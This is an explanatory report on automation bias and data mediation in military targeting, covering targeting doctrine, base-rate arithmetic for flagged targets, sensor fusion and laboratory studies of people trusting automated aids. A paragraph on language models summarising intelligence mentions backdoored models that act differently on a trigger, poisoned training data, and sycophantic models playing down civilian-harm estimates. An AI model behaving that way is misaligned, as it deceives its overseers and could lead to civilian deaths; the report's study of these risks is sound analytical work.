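# Automation bias and human doubt in military targeting with sensor data and AI

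## How targets are chosen, and how people misjudge a machine's advice

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, matching a weapon to it and checking the result. Armed forces have used computers for this for decades, and more recently have added software that searches drone video, satellite images, phone records and other data and recommends particular people or objects for attack. A system has a human in the loop if no attack can proceed until a person approves it. How much protection this gives depends on how well that person judges the machine's advice. People sometimes rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. People also sometimes reject good advice.

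### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Countries divide the work of targeting differently. The American process, described in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases. A commander sets objectives and priorities. Staff find targets that serve those objectives, study them and rank them. They then work out which weapons would have the desired effect and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander approves, changes or rejects the list and assigns forces to the approved targets. Units plan and fly their missions. Finally, analysts assess what the attack achieved and whether to attack again. The phases overlap, and new information can send a target back to an earlier phase.

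Most of the questioning happens in the second phase. It begins with a target nomination, a proposal to attack a particular person or object. Staff open an electronic folder on the target and gather intelligence in it. If the commander wishes, intelligence agencies then vet the target, checking whether the staff have understood what it is. The doctrine reserves vetting for targets that staff could easily mistake for something else, or that may serve civilians as well as the enemy, because the agencies could not vet everything. The agencies' findings do not bind the commander. A board or similar body then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when forces may fire. By the time a pilot receives a planned target, several people have had a chance to object to it, at least on paper.

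Targets that turn up in the middle of operations get less of this. The doctrine prescribes a shorter sequence for them, usually within the current 24 hours: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A sensor detects something of interest. Other sensors fix its location and establish positive identification, the degree of certainty about a target's identity that the rules of the operation require before attack. Someone keeps watch on it. In the "target" step, staff validate it, check for restrictions, estimate civilian harm and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority approves the attack. The general standards of care stay the same, but staff may know less about the target when they fire. If one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

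Under this doctrine, nobody may decide on a strike that could kill civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent, before or during it, that the target is unlawful. Both rules depend on a person being in a position to notice that something is wrong.

Software can now make recommendations at most points in the cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses the cycle into four phases and describes the uses in each. People still set the overall goals, and AI help with this is mostly an aspiration. In the search for targets, software reportedly already nominates and ranks them, for instance by flagging a person whose daily movements resemble those of known suspects. One American company has advertised a chatbot that helps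 choose which bomb to use. During the attack, software can track a target or alert an operator when a particular phone arrives at a particular address, and afterwards it can help estimate the damage. People still validate the target and approve the strike, but they work from a list that software helped compile, and a target that the software ranked low may never reach them. For this reason, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues that such systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

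### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that processes data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. It does not have to use AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, mention programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed with a simple formula, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Machine-learning systems instead extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how they got from input to output. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the user's judgment, which is disputed.

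Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses almost the same words in its 2023 directive, whose definition is reprinted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Under that definition, a weapon is autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the distinction depends on "target judgment". The machine's sophistication matters little, and some writers count the landmine as an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition. The American wording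 may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

The same equipment can fall on either side of the line. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In manual mode the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system fires by itself.

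An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes no harm until a person believes it and acts on it. This is the argument for regarding decision support as safer, but it holds only to the extent that the person can challenge the output. Diplomats have concentrated on autonomous weapons, with modest results. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the latest failure to American and Russian opposition.

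### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Suppose that software identifies a white van behind a warehouse as carrying rockets and recommends attacking it. An officer has to approve or reject the strike. The software is either right or wrong about the van, and the officer either follows or rejects its advice.

| | The officer follows the advice | The officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
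| **The advice is right: the van carries rockets** | Correct approval. The strike destroys the rockets. | Mistaken rejection. The van drives away and its crew fires the rockets that night. |
| **The advice is wrong: the van belongs to a baker** | Commission error. The strike kills the baker. | Correct rejection. The officer notices bread trays in the video and calls off the strike. |

"Right" here means right about the van. An attack on a van full of rockets can still be unlawful if it would kill too many people nearby, so even in the top left cell, the officer has a decision to make.

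A commission error means acting on a system's wrong advice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, pair it with the omission error, in which a person fails to act or notice because the system gave no alert. The table has no cell for omission errors because they occur when there is no advice to follow. Suppose the same software is meant to warn of civilians near a target but gives no warning when a school bus pulls up beside the van. An officer who takes the lack of a warning as proof that the street is empty, and does not look at the video, has made an omission error.

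Automation complacency is a closely related failure in which people monitor a system less because they trust it to work. Kahn and colleagues describe this loss of vigilance as part of automation bias, but it deserves its own name because the remedies differ. An officer who has stopped watching the screen needs a reason to look at it, but that would not help an officer who sees the bread trays and approves the strike anyway.

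The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. It tends to get less attention in debates about civilian deaths, but it also has victims, as the rockets in the table show. If the officer's own guesses about vans are worse than the software's, rejecting its advice can also lead to targeting the wrong van.

Calibrated trust lies between the two, with reliance that rises and falls with the system's actual accuracy. If the software recognises rocket carriers well on open desert roads but badly in crowded towns, an officer with calibrated trust would approve more readily in the desert and ask for a second source in the town. This is hard because the officer has to know where the software fails, and a general instruction to be sceptical doesn't provide that knowledge.

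A bias is a pattern over many decisions, so no single cell of the table proves one. Even an officer whose trust is perfectly calibrated will sometimes follow wrong advice, when the evidence available at the time favoured it. Finding a bias requires comparing how often people follow the machine with how often they should.

Kahn and colleagues describe three sources of influence that can lead a trained person to defer to a machine against the evidence: the user (experience, confidence), the design of the system (what it displays and how it fails) and the organisation (training, procedures, rules). They stress that the problem is older than AI. A faulty accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, because managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was wrong.

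*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) describes psychological reasons why people defer to a machine. Under time pressure, they rely on fast, automatic judgment, and the machine's answer becomes an anchor that keeps their later thinking closer to it than it would otherwise be. What is on the screen also draws attention away from what is not, so a listed target seems more solid than an alternative the officer would have to think of unaided. Another reason the paper gives is fear of blame. An officer who overrides the system and is wrong has made a personal mistake, whereas one who approves its bad advice can point to the machine. Deferring for this reason is a sensible response to a bad incentive and hardly a bias, so training people to think more carefully would not remove it.

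Time pressure also undercuts one of the main arguments for using AI, which is that faster detection should give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues examine nuclear early warning, where a missile may arrive less than 30 minutes after launch. A rare false alarm could start a war, so somebody has to verify the machine's answer, and this may use up the minutes the machine saved. In conventional targeting, a commander can often allow more time, and the pressure may come from the commander's wish to keep up with the software.

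### What "doubt" means

People who write about human judgment in targeting use the word "doubt" for three things that can come apart.

One is a feeling of uncertainty, as when the officer looks at the van and hesitates. Fatigue, experience and the layout of the display can strengthen or weaken this feeling without changing what is in the van.

Doubt can also mean a probability of error, which exists whether or not anybody feels uneasy. Amoroso and colleagues point out that even extensive testing, which can establish how accurate a system is over many cases, cannot fully predict what it will do in the next one. If the software was right about 95 of 100 vans in trials, the officer has some indication of how it performs on similar vans. But if the van behind the warehouse is half under a tarpaulin, in a kind of town that the trials never included, the chance of error may be far above five per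 cent, and the officer has no figure for it.

Finally, doubt can be a legal standard. Under the rule of doubt in the law of war, an attacker must presume that a person is a civilian if the person's status is in doubt. A commander's requirement of positive identification also sets a threshold, but under the rules of a particular operation. An officer may feel certain and still fall short of either standard if they have looked at too little evidence to justify that certainty.

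The distinction matters because researchers measure different things. Experimenters who ask soldiers how far they trust a machine learn about their feelings, engineers who count a system's mistakes estimate a probability, and lawyers who review a strike assess whether the attackers met the standard. Soldiers who report a healthy distrust of AI may therefore still approve strikes they should refuse.

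### Check or formality

Accounts conflict on what human approval achieves in practice. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argues that decision support can degrade the judgment that legal compliance depends on. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports from Gaza in which an Israeli source described the human reviewer as a "rubber stamp". But an article in the legal journal JUSTICE says the Israeli army uses AI only in the early gathering of intelligence, and that people corroborate its results and obtain legal review before any attack. The stakes have grown as operations have sped up. According to media reports cited in CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, the American Maven Smart System was a key enabler of rapid targeting in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

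An approval rate cannot show whether a reviewer checks the recommendations. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right, a perfect reviewer approves those 80 and rejects the other 20. A reviewer who approves 80 at random, without looking, will on average approve 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Both have an approval rate of 80 per cent. Telling them apart requires knowing what each proposed target really was, what the reviewer could see of it, and whether there was time to look.

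## How sensor data becomes a target recommendation

An officer reviewing a target recommendation sees sensor recordings and existing database records that software has combined on a screen, and rarely sees the target itself. Data mediation is the term for how this process shapes what an operator can see and believe about a target. Some of it is unavoidable, since nobody has time to watch all the video that drones collect, but it also removes much of what might have made the officer hesitate.

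### From the camera to the screen

Suppose a drone films the baker's white van behind the warehouse. The camera records the van's roof and outline, less clearly in haze, but not what is inside. A radar would give the van's distance and speed but very little about what kind of vehicle it is. A phone intercept would place a handset near a particular mast without showing who is carrying the phone. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), catalogues such gaps. It points out that when a sensor cannot detect hidden objects, a lack of them in its data does not prove that none are there. Recorded positions also have errors, even though a coordinate looks like an exact point on a map. Early in the Iraq war, American forces often located targets by satellite-navigation coordinates that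 were accurate only to within 100 metres.

In the next step, detection, software compares the shape in the image with patterns from earlier images. It might give "van" a score of 0.90, "ambulance" 0.07 and "lorry" 0.03. If only the top answer is passed on, nobody at later stages knows that the software had identified an ambulance as a possibility. Detection can also be much less accurate outside the laboratory. The ICRC report cites a US Air Force targeting system with a supposed success rate of 90 per cent and an actual rate closer to 25 per cent, as an example of how subtle changes in data collection can cause errors.

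Software tracks a moving white van by linking the detection in each frame to one in the next. If the van goes under a bridge and two white vans come out, the software has to attach the old track to one of them. The map shows the track as an unbroken line, with the guess under the bridge drawn the same way as the ten minutes of clear view before it.

Fusion means combining data about the same thing from several sources. The software might link the van to a phone that was near the warehouse at ten o'clock and to a database entry that lists the warehouse as a rocket store. Perhaps an analyst made that entry three years ago on the word of one informant, and the armed group has since moved out. After fusion, the entry's age and origin may be kept in a field that the officer could open, or they may be lost. Uncertainty about position is measured in metres, uncertainty about identity is a probability,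 and the age of a record is measured in months or years. According to the ICRC report, no single measure covers such different kinds of uncertainty, and fusing several inaccurate sources can increase the total. The officer may instead think the uncertainty has fallen, because a van linked to three sources looks better supported than a van linked to one.

The software now labels the van "rocket transporter" and gives it a score of 0.87. The label depends on assumptions as well as measurements. Software can count the calls between two phones exactly, but treating their owners as members of one organisation requires assuming that so many calls indicate such a tie and that nobody else uses the phones. A "threat" label means that an object shares features with earlier threats. Developers increasingly train systems on data instead of writing rules for such labels, as *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes,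 so there may be no rule for the officer to read. The score measures how well the van fits a pattern, which is different from an 87 per cent chance that it carries rockets. To find out how often vans with that score carry rockets, someone would have to test the software in a similar town.

A cut-off then turns the score into a yes or a no. If the cut-off is 0.80, the baker's van goes on the list. Another van that scores 0.79 does not, and the officer never learns about it.

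A target recommendation may appear on the screen as a red icon with a label, but designers can give analysts more information. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives the example of a ranked list that shows each target with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. Still, on-screen warnings help only if people heed them. According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), officials ignored the targeting platform's alerts to re-verify old intelligence before that strike in Iran.

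### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that an army uses software to screen the 100,000 adults of a city, of whom 2,000 are fighters and 98,000 are civilians. If the software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of the civilians, it flags 1,800 fighters and 4,900 civilians. Although these error rates seem low, only about 27 per cent of the 6,700 people flagged are fighters, because the city has far more civilians than fighters.

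The figure is low because the base rate, the share of fighters in the population, is only 2 per cent. Before screening, the odds that a given adult is a fighter are therefore 2 to 98. A flag is 18 times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian (90 per cent divided by 5 per cent), so it multiplies the odds by 18, to 36 to 98. A flagged person is still more likely to be a civilian than a fighter.

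Overall accuracy hides this problem. The software classifies 94,900 of the 100,000 adults correctly, so its maker could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate, but software that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate. Readers therefore need to know the denominator of any published error rate. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports that the Israeli system Lavender errs in about 10 per cent of cases, and the meaning of that figure depends heavily on whether the "cases" are all the people screened or only those flagged.

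If a reviewer then rejects half of the false flags and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the true ones, 2,450 civilians and 1,710 fighters are approved for attack. The reviewer has spared another 2,450 civilians, but only about 41 per cent of the approvals are correct.

Armies seldom screen a whole city with one piece of software and then attack everyone it flags. If earlier intelligence had narrowed the search to a group of 100,000 people, 20,000 of them fighters, the same software would flag 18,000 fighters and 4,000 civilians, and 82 per cent of its flags would be right. An operator therefore needs to know the share of fighters in the group being searched (the base rate), as well as the software's error rates, to judge how far to trust a flag.

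### Moving the cut-off

The army could demand a higher score before flagging anyone. This would put fewer civilians on the list but miss more fighters. The table uses the same city and reviewer, and adds a looser and a stricter cut-off with invented but plausible error rates. The looser cut-off flags 98 per cent of fighters and 15 per cent of civilians, while the stricter one flags 60 per cent of fighters and 1 per cent of civilians.

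| Cut-off | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Flags that are right | Approvals that are right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1,960 | 40 | 14,700 | 12% | 20% |
| Middle | 1,800 | 200 | 4,900 | 27% | 41% |
| Strict | 1,200 | 800 | 980 | 55% | 70% |

Better sensors or software can reduce both missed fighters and wrongly flagged civilians at the same time. Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. How many missed fighters are worth one wrongly flagged civilian is a moral and legal question, which engineers cannot settle by improving the system. The choice is also easy to overlook, because a commander can get more targets by having someone lower the cut-off, and the officer who reviews them sees a longer list but not the change that produced it.

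The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces 2012 slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA) about a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan. The analysts had seven known courier phones. They hid each one in turn, trained a program on the other six and a large random sample of phones, and checked whether it could find the hidden one from patterns of calls and travel. According to the slides, the false alarm rate was very low "if we're allowed to miss half of them". At that cut-off it was 0.18 per cent, or about 99,000 false hits across the 55 million, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*

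After the analysts added more training data, the false-positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent, which still meant about 4,400 phones wrongly flagged. If the country had 1,000 courier phones, a generous guess, the program would have found 500 of them, and roughly one flag in ten would have been right. The estimate that it would miss half is unreliable because it rests on seven phones. One of the highest scores went to a journalist for Al Jazeera. A reporter who covers armed groups travels to the same places as their couriers and may well call the same people. The slides do not connect any score to a strike, and Popular Science notes that outsiders do not know whether the agency refined, dropped or used the program.

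### Sources that only look independent

An army can check a weak flag against a second source. In the city of 100,000, suppose it has a second system that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are independent of the first's. The second system also flags 90 per cent of the 1,800 fighters already flagged, but only 5 per cent of the 4,900 civilians. That leaves 1,620 fighters and 245 civilians, so about 87 per cent of the people flagged by both systems are fighters.

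If the second system only reads the first one's data, it will confirm all 6,700 flags, and the share of correct flags stays at 27 per cent. Most real pairs of sources fall in between. Suppose both systems respond to visits to a particular market, so that the second repeats half of the first one's false flags. It then confirms 1,620 fighters and 2,450 civilians, and about 40 per cent of the confirmed flags are correct. All three cases can look the same to the officer, whose screen shows two sources in agreement.

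In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American planners, working without machine learning, had mislocated the intended target. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director George Tenet's testimony to Congress, explains the error. The CIA had a street address for the target, a Yugoslav military procurement office. An intelligence officer tried to locate the address with three maps, none of which showed the office, and a land-navigation method that gives only an approximate position. The officer picked a building about 300 metres from the right one.

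Several reviews followed. Nobody questioned the method at three CIA meetings about the target. The target package included no caution about the location, so military reviewers assumed the location was accurate. They checked the coordinates on the target sheet against a database where an analyst had entered the same information, which Tenet called a "circular process". They also looked for embassies nearby, but every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had its old address, about four miles away, because none had recorded its move in 1996.

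SKYNET may have had a milder form of the problem. Its additional training data came from phone numbers in the agency's own reports about couriers, and the analysts were encouraged that 21 of the 500 top-scoring phones were already under surveillance. If the agency had chosen those phones for the same sort of travel, the overlap partly shows that the program had learned how the agency already picked suspects.

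The same reasoning applies to human reviewers. The reviewer in the calculation rejected half of the false flags, but a reviewer needs evidence to tell which flags are false. An officer who sees the raw video may well catch a mistake in the software's detection, since Amoroso and colleagues note that machine vision sometimes fails on images that people read easily. But if the evidence itself is wrong, as with a three-year-old database entry or a phone that has changed hands, even a careful second look at it will not reveal the fault. An independent check needs information from outside the system, such as from a call to someone who knows the street. Some American officials knew where the Chinese embassy was, but nobody asked them. The ICRC report recommends designing systems so that users can check an output against another source of information.

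### What fusion can reveal

There is a good case for armies to combine their data. If one database lists a building as a barracks and another lists it as a clinic, the contradiction can go unnoticed for years unless a system brings the records together. Nadibaidze and colleagues include this broader collection and analysis of information among the humanitarian arguments for decision support, because better information about civilians can help an attacker take precautions.

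The embassy bombing also supports this case. A 1997 report gave the embassy's correct address, but only incidentally, and nobody entered it in the databases. An intelligence officer who was not working on the target learned of it by chance, remembered that the procurement office was a block away, and found information that tended to confirm this. The officer phoned colleagues in Naples, but the warning did not get through clearly, and the aircraft flew. Software that checked the target against all the government's information about the area might have flagged the discrepancy weeks earlier. In a more recent case, an analyst's 2019 note about changes at the site in Minab was stored in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

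Whether fusing databases exposes contradictions depends on what the software does when records disagree. It can keep both records and alert someone. It can also choose the record with the higher score, or average the two, and pass on a single answer, which hides the contradiction more thoroughly than keeping the databases separate would. A system built to produce a single picture quickly will tend to pass on a single answer, because every alert takes up an analyst's time. Fusion also cannot supply a fact that nobody recorded.

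### Language models that summarise intelligence

Much intelligence is text, such as intercepted conversations, informants' reports and social media posts. Language models can now summarize it in a few paragraphs or answer questions about it, and armed forces are interested in using them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System includes Anthropic's model Claude. The Brazilian Air Force funded *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), a study with volunteer military analysts.

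A summary is another stage of data mediation, and it can remove doubt in a way that is hard to spot. An informant's report might read, "A neighbour thinks the van may have carried rockets last spring." A summary that reads "The van has carried rockets" leaves out the neighbour, the date and the word "may", and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell that anything is missing. The public evidence on how often this happens comes mainly from related fields. In crisis reporting, where software sorts social media posts about disasters, *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) reports that earlier systems typically treated every post as equally certain once it had a label. Its alternative gives each post one score for plausibility and another for confidence, and includes both in the final report.

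Such scores are useful only if they reflect how likely the model is to be right. Research on cyber threat intelligence, where models extract the names of hacker groups and software flaws from written reports, gives reason for caution. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes how a model can extract different information from the same text when a user gives it the same instructions twice. It also describes how, if a model assigns too low a confidence to a software flaw that really is in the report, an automated process with a cut-off will probably discard the flaw, and the analyst will never see it.

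A follow-up, *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), separates three properties that are easy to confuse. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer each time, even if that answer is wrong. Its confidence scores are useful for ranking if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The scores are calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of answers with a score of 0.9 are right. An officer who gets the same answer from a model three times has learned about its consistency but may feel reassured about its accuracy. A good average can also mislead, because a model that usually summarises well may do badly on the document at hand. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) proposes measuring how much quality varies between documents.

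Full intelligence work requires more than extraction. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, sets a standard under which readers can trace every claim to a source, confidence levels are calibrated, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst checks for errors and hostile content. None of the papers it reviewed showed a system that fully met this standard. The review covers only research published up to mid-2026, and armed forces may have better systems that they do not discuss. Models are also improving quickly, but a more capable model still cannot calculate a record's age without its date.

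Some failures are particular to language models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several that researchers have observed in experiments and could plausibly occur in military use. An adversary could corrupt the training data or feed the model false reports during operations. Someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but differently when a trigger appears. A model may also be sycophantic and give users the answer they seem to want, for instance by playing down an estimate of civilian harm that would complicate the mission. Sycophancy is a particular problem for a reviewer who wants a second opinion. If the officer asks the model to confirm that the warehouse is a rocket store, the reply may draw on the same three-year-old entry and lean towards yes because of how the officer phrased the question.

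## Laboratory studies of people using automated aids

Laboratory researchers can measure whether people check an automated aid's advice, which an army's approval rate does not show. They make the aid fail at chosen moments and count how many of the failures people catch. Psychologists first did this with pilots, and others later applied the method to simulated targeting.

### The flight simulator experiments

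In 1992 the American psychologist Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues gave pilots in a simulator the signs of an engine fire. Some pilots had a traditional checklist, and others had an automated one that advised them to shut down the wrong engine. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75 per cent of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, compared with 25 per cent of those with the traditional checklist.

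Mosier and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, then studied whether people notice less when they have an aid. Their best-known experiment, with Mark Burdick of NASA, appeared in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

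Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly. For the six unannounced events, the experimenters counted any response as a success, because it showed that the student had noticed the event.

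| Events | Students without the aid | Students with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | about 6 (they saw no false instruction) | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions (commission errors), even though they could have caught each one by glancing at a gauge they knew was always correct. Only one student in the aided group followed none of the wrong instructions.

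Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. It helped them handle about eleven more events correctly and led to about six extra errors. That is a net benefit if every event matters equally, but in targeting, an army might approve strikes on eleven real rocket carriers more quickly and kill six bakers by mistake.

The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still followed it when it was wrong, so asking people how far they trust a machine is a poor way to find out how they will use it.

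Professional pilots also made these mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who studied airline pilots in 1998, found that pilots were also likely to "remember" supporting signs that had not been present. An operator who sincerely reports having checked the evidence before a bad decision may therefore be mistaken.

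Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues report that more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which wrong computer advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow it.

### Simulated targeting

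In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested 18 people on a "sensor to shooter" game, in which players decided which forces should engage which targets. One version of the automated aid only organised the relevant information, while three others recommended decisions. The researchers also varied how often the aid was right.

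Good advice made people faster. When the more reliable aid was wrong, people given a recommended decision lost more accuracy than people given organised information. When the less reliable aid was wrong, both kinds of help led to worse decisions. The paper advises designers who cannot guarantee correct recommendations to let users inspect the raw data instead. For the officer reviewing the white van, this would mean a display showing the video, the phone record and the date of the warehouse entry, with no red icon.

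Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied the control of Tomahawk cruise missiles, which operators can redirect in flight to newly discovered targets. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Cummings reports evidence of automation bias when the computer recommended a single course of action. Operators have little time to think of alternatives while a missile is in the air.

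Mary Dzindolet and colleagues obtained a different result from students who searched photographs of terrain for camouflaged soldiers. Their *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002) covers three experiments with nearly 275 students in all. The students favoured automated aids over human ones in questionnaires, but during the task they tended to rely on their own judgment and were more likely to neglect good help from a machine than from a person. The researchers suggest this is because people expect machines to be nearly perfect and so judge their mistakes harshly. In a 2003 follow-up, students trusted the aid at first but came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing them make errors.

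This is algorithm aversion, and the task in which it occurred resembles targeting more than watching gauges does. The same person could plausibly follow an aid when its mistakes go unnoticed and abandon it after an obvious one. Soldiers seldom learn quickly whether the software was right about a target, so they may have few of the experiences that made Dzindolet's students sceptical.

### Reconsidering a decision to kill

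Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied people who never learned whether the machine had been right. Participants imagined controlling an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw a series of eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each. Each picture was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence.

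Before the task, the experimenters showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. After participants made an identification, a robot agreed or disagreed with it. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its answers were random. They could then keep or change their identification, and finally they chose whether to fire a missile.

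The first experiment used 135 undergraduates and the second used 423 American adults online. Almost everyone kept their identification when the robot agreed. When it disagreed, most people changed it:

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed the decision whether to kill | 62% | 67% |
| Accuracy before hearing from the robot | 72% | 65% |
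| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

When the robot disagreed, the online adults' final answers were right less than half the time. If someone is right 65 per cent of the time, a random adviser who disagrees is right only 35 per cent of the time, so each change of mind was more likely to make an answer wrong than right. Because the robot disagreed in only half of the rounds, accuracy over the whole task fell by about half as much as the table shows.

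People who kept their initial judgment had started out more confident, averaging about 66 out of 100, compared with about 49 for those who changed it. The robot's agreement raised people's confidence by about 16 points, even though it carried no information. An officer who checks a correct identification against a worthless second source could become more confident in the same way.

Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people may resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to hold fire. A robot with a human face and gestures had only slightly more influence than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box (68 against 65 per cent).

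These results are weaker evidence of automation bias than the high percentages suggest. Skitka's students could check a perfectly accurate gauge, whereas the drone participants had only a fading memory of a picture. If the drone participants believed that the robot was better at the task, as the online group on average did, it was reasonable to defer to it when unsure. Their mistake was to believe this without any evidence of how well it performed. The experiments also had no group that received random advice from a human, so they cannot show whether people would have resisted a person more.

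### Why people miss the machine's errors

The simplest explanation is that people's attention is elsewhere. Skitka's students were busy with the joystick, and an aid that announced nearly every event gave them a reason to stop watching the gauges. A heavy workload makes automation bias worse but isn't necessary for it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in work with no competing task, such as reading heart traces and looking for cancer in scans.

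People also use the machine's answer as a shortcut because checking takes effort. Skitka tested whether people who follow wrong instructions fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and discount it. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to turn off, and each time the experimenters told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

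When both sources were in plain view, the students usually followed the more reliable one. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people had made commission errors in the simulator mainly because they failed to check. However, some students consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges. Real operators also rarely get such exact figures for both sources.

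Jovchevski and colleagues call it "weak" automation bias when a person follows a machine without consulting available contrary evidence, and "strong" automation bias when the person knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. An officer who never opens the video of the van shows the weak form, and one who sees the bread trays and still approves the strike shows the strong form. Jovchevski and colleagues associate the strong form with excessive trust. In Holbrook's experiments, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to defer to it, which gives some support to the role of trust.

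Working with a machine may also resemble working in a group, where people tend to make less effort because others share the task. Skitka suggested this comparison when speaking to Aviation Today. It fits the 1999 experiment, in which students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who had made many errors may have found it convenient afterwards to say that the aid had been responsible.

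An accurate aid can discourage people from checking it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote the same review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who needs two minutes to check a recommendation will find an error every ten minutes, on average, if one recommendation in five is wrong. If one in a hundred is wrong, finding an error takes more than three hours, and most people will stop checking before then.

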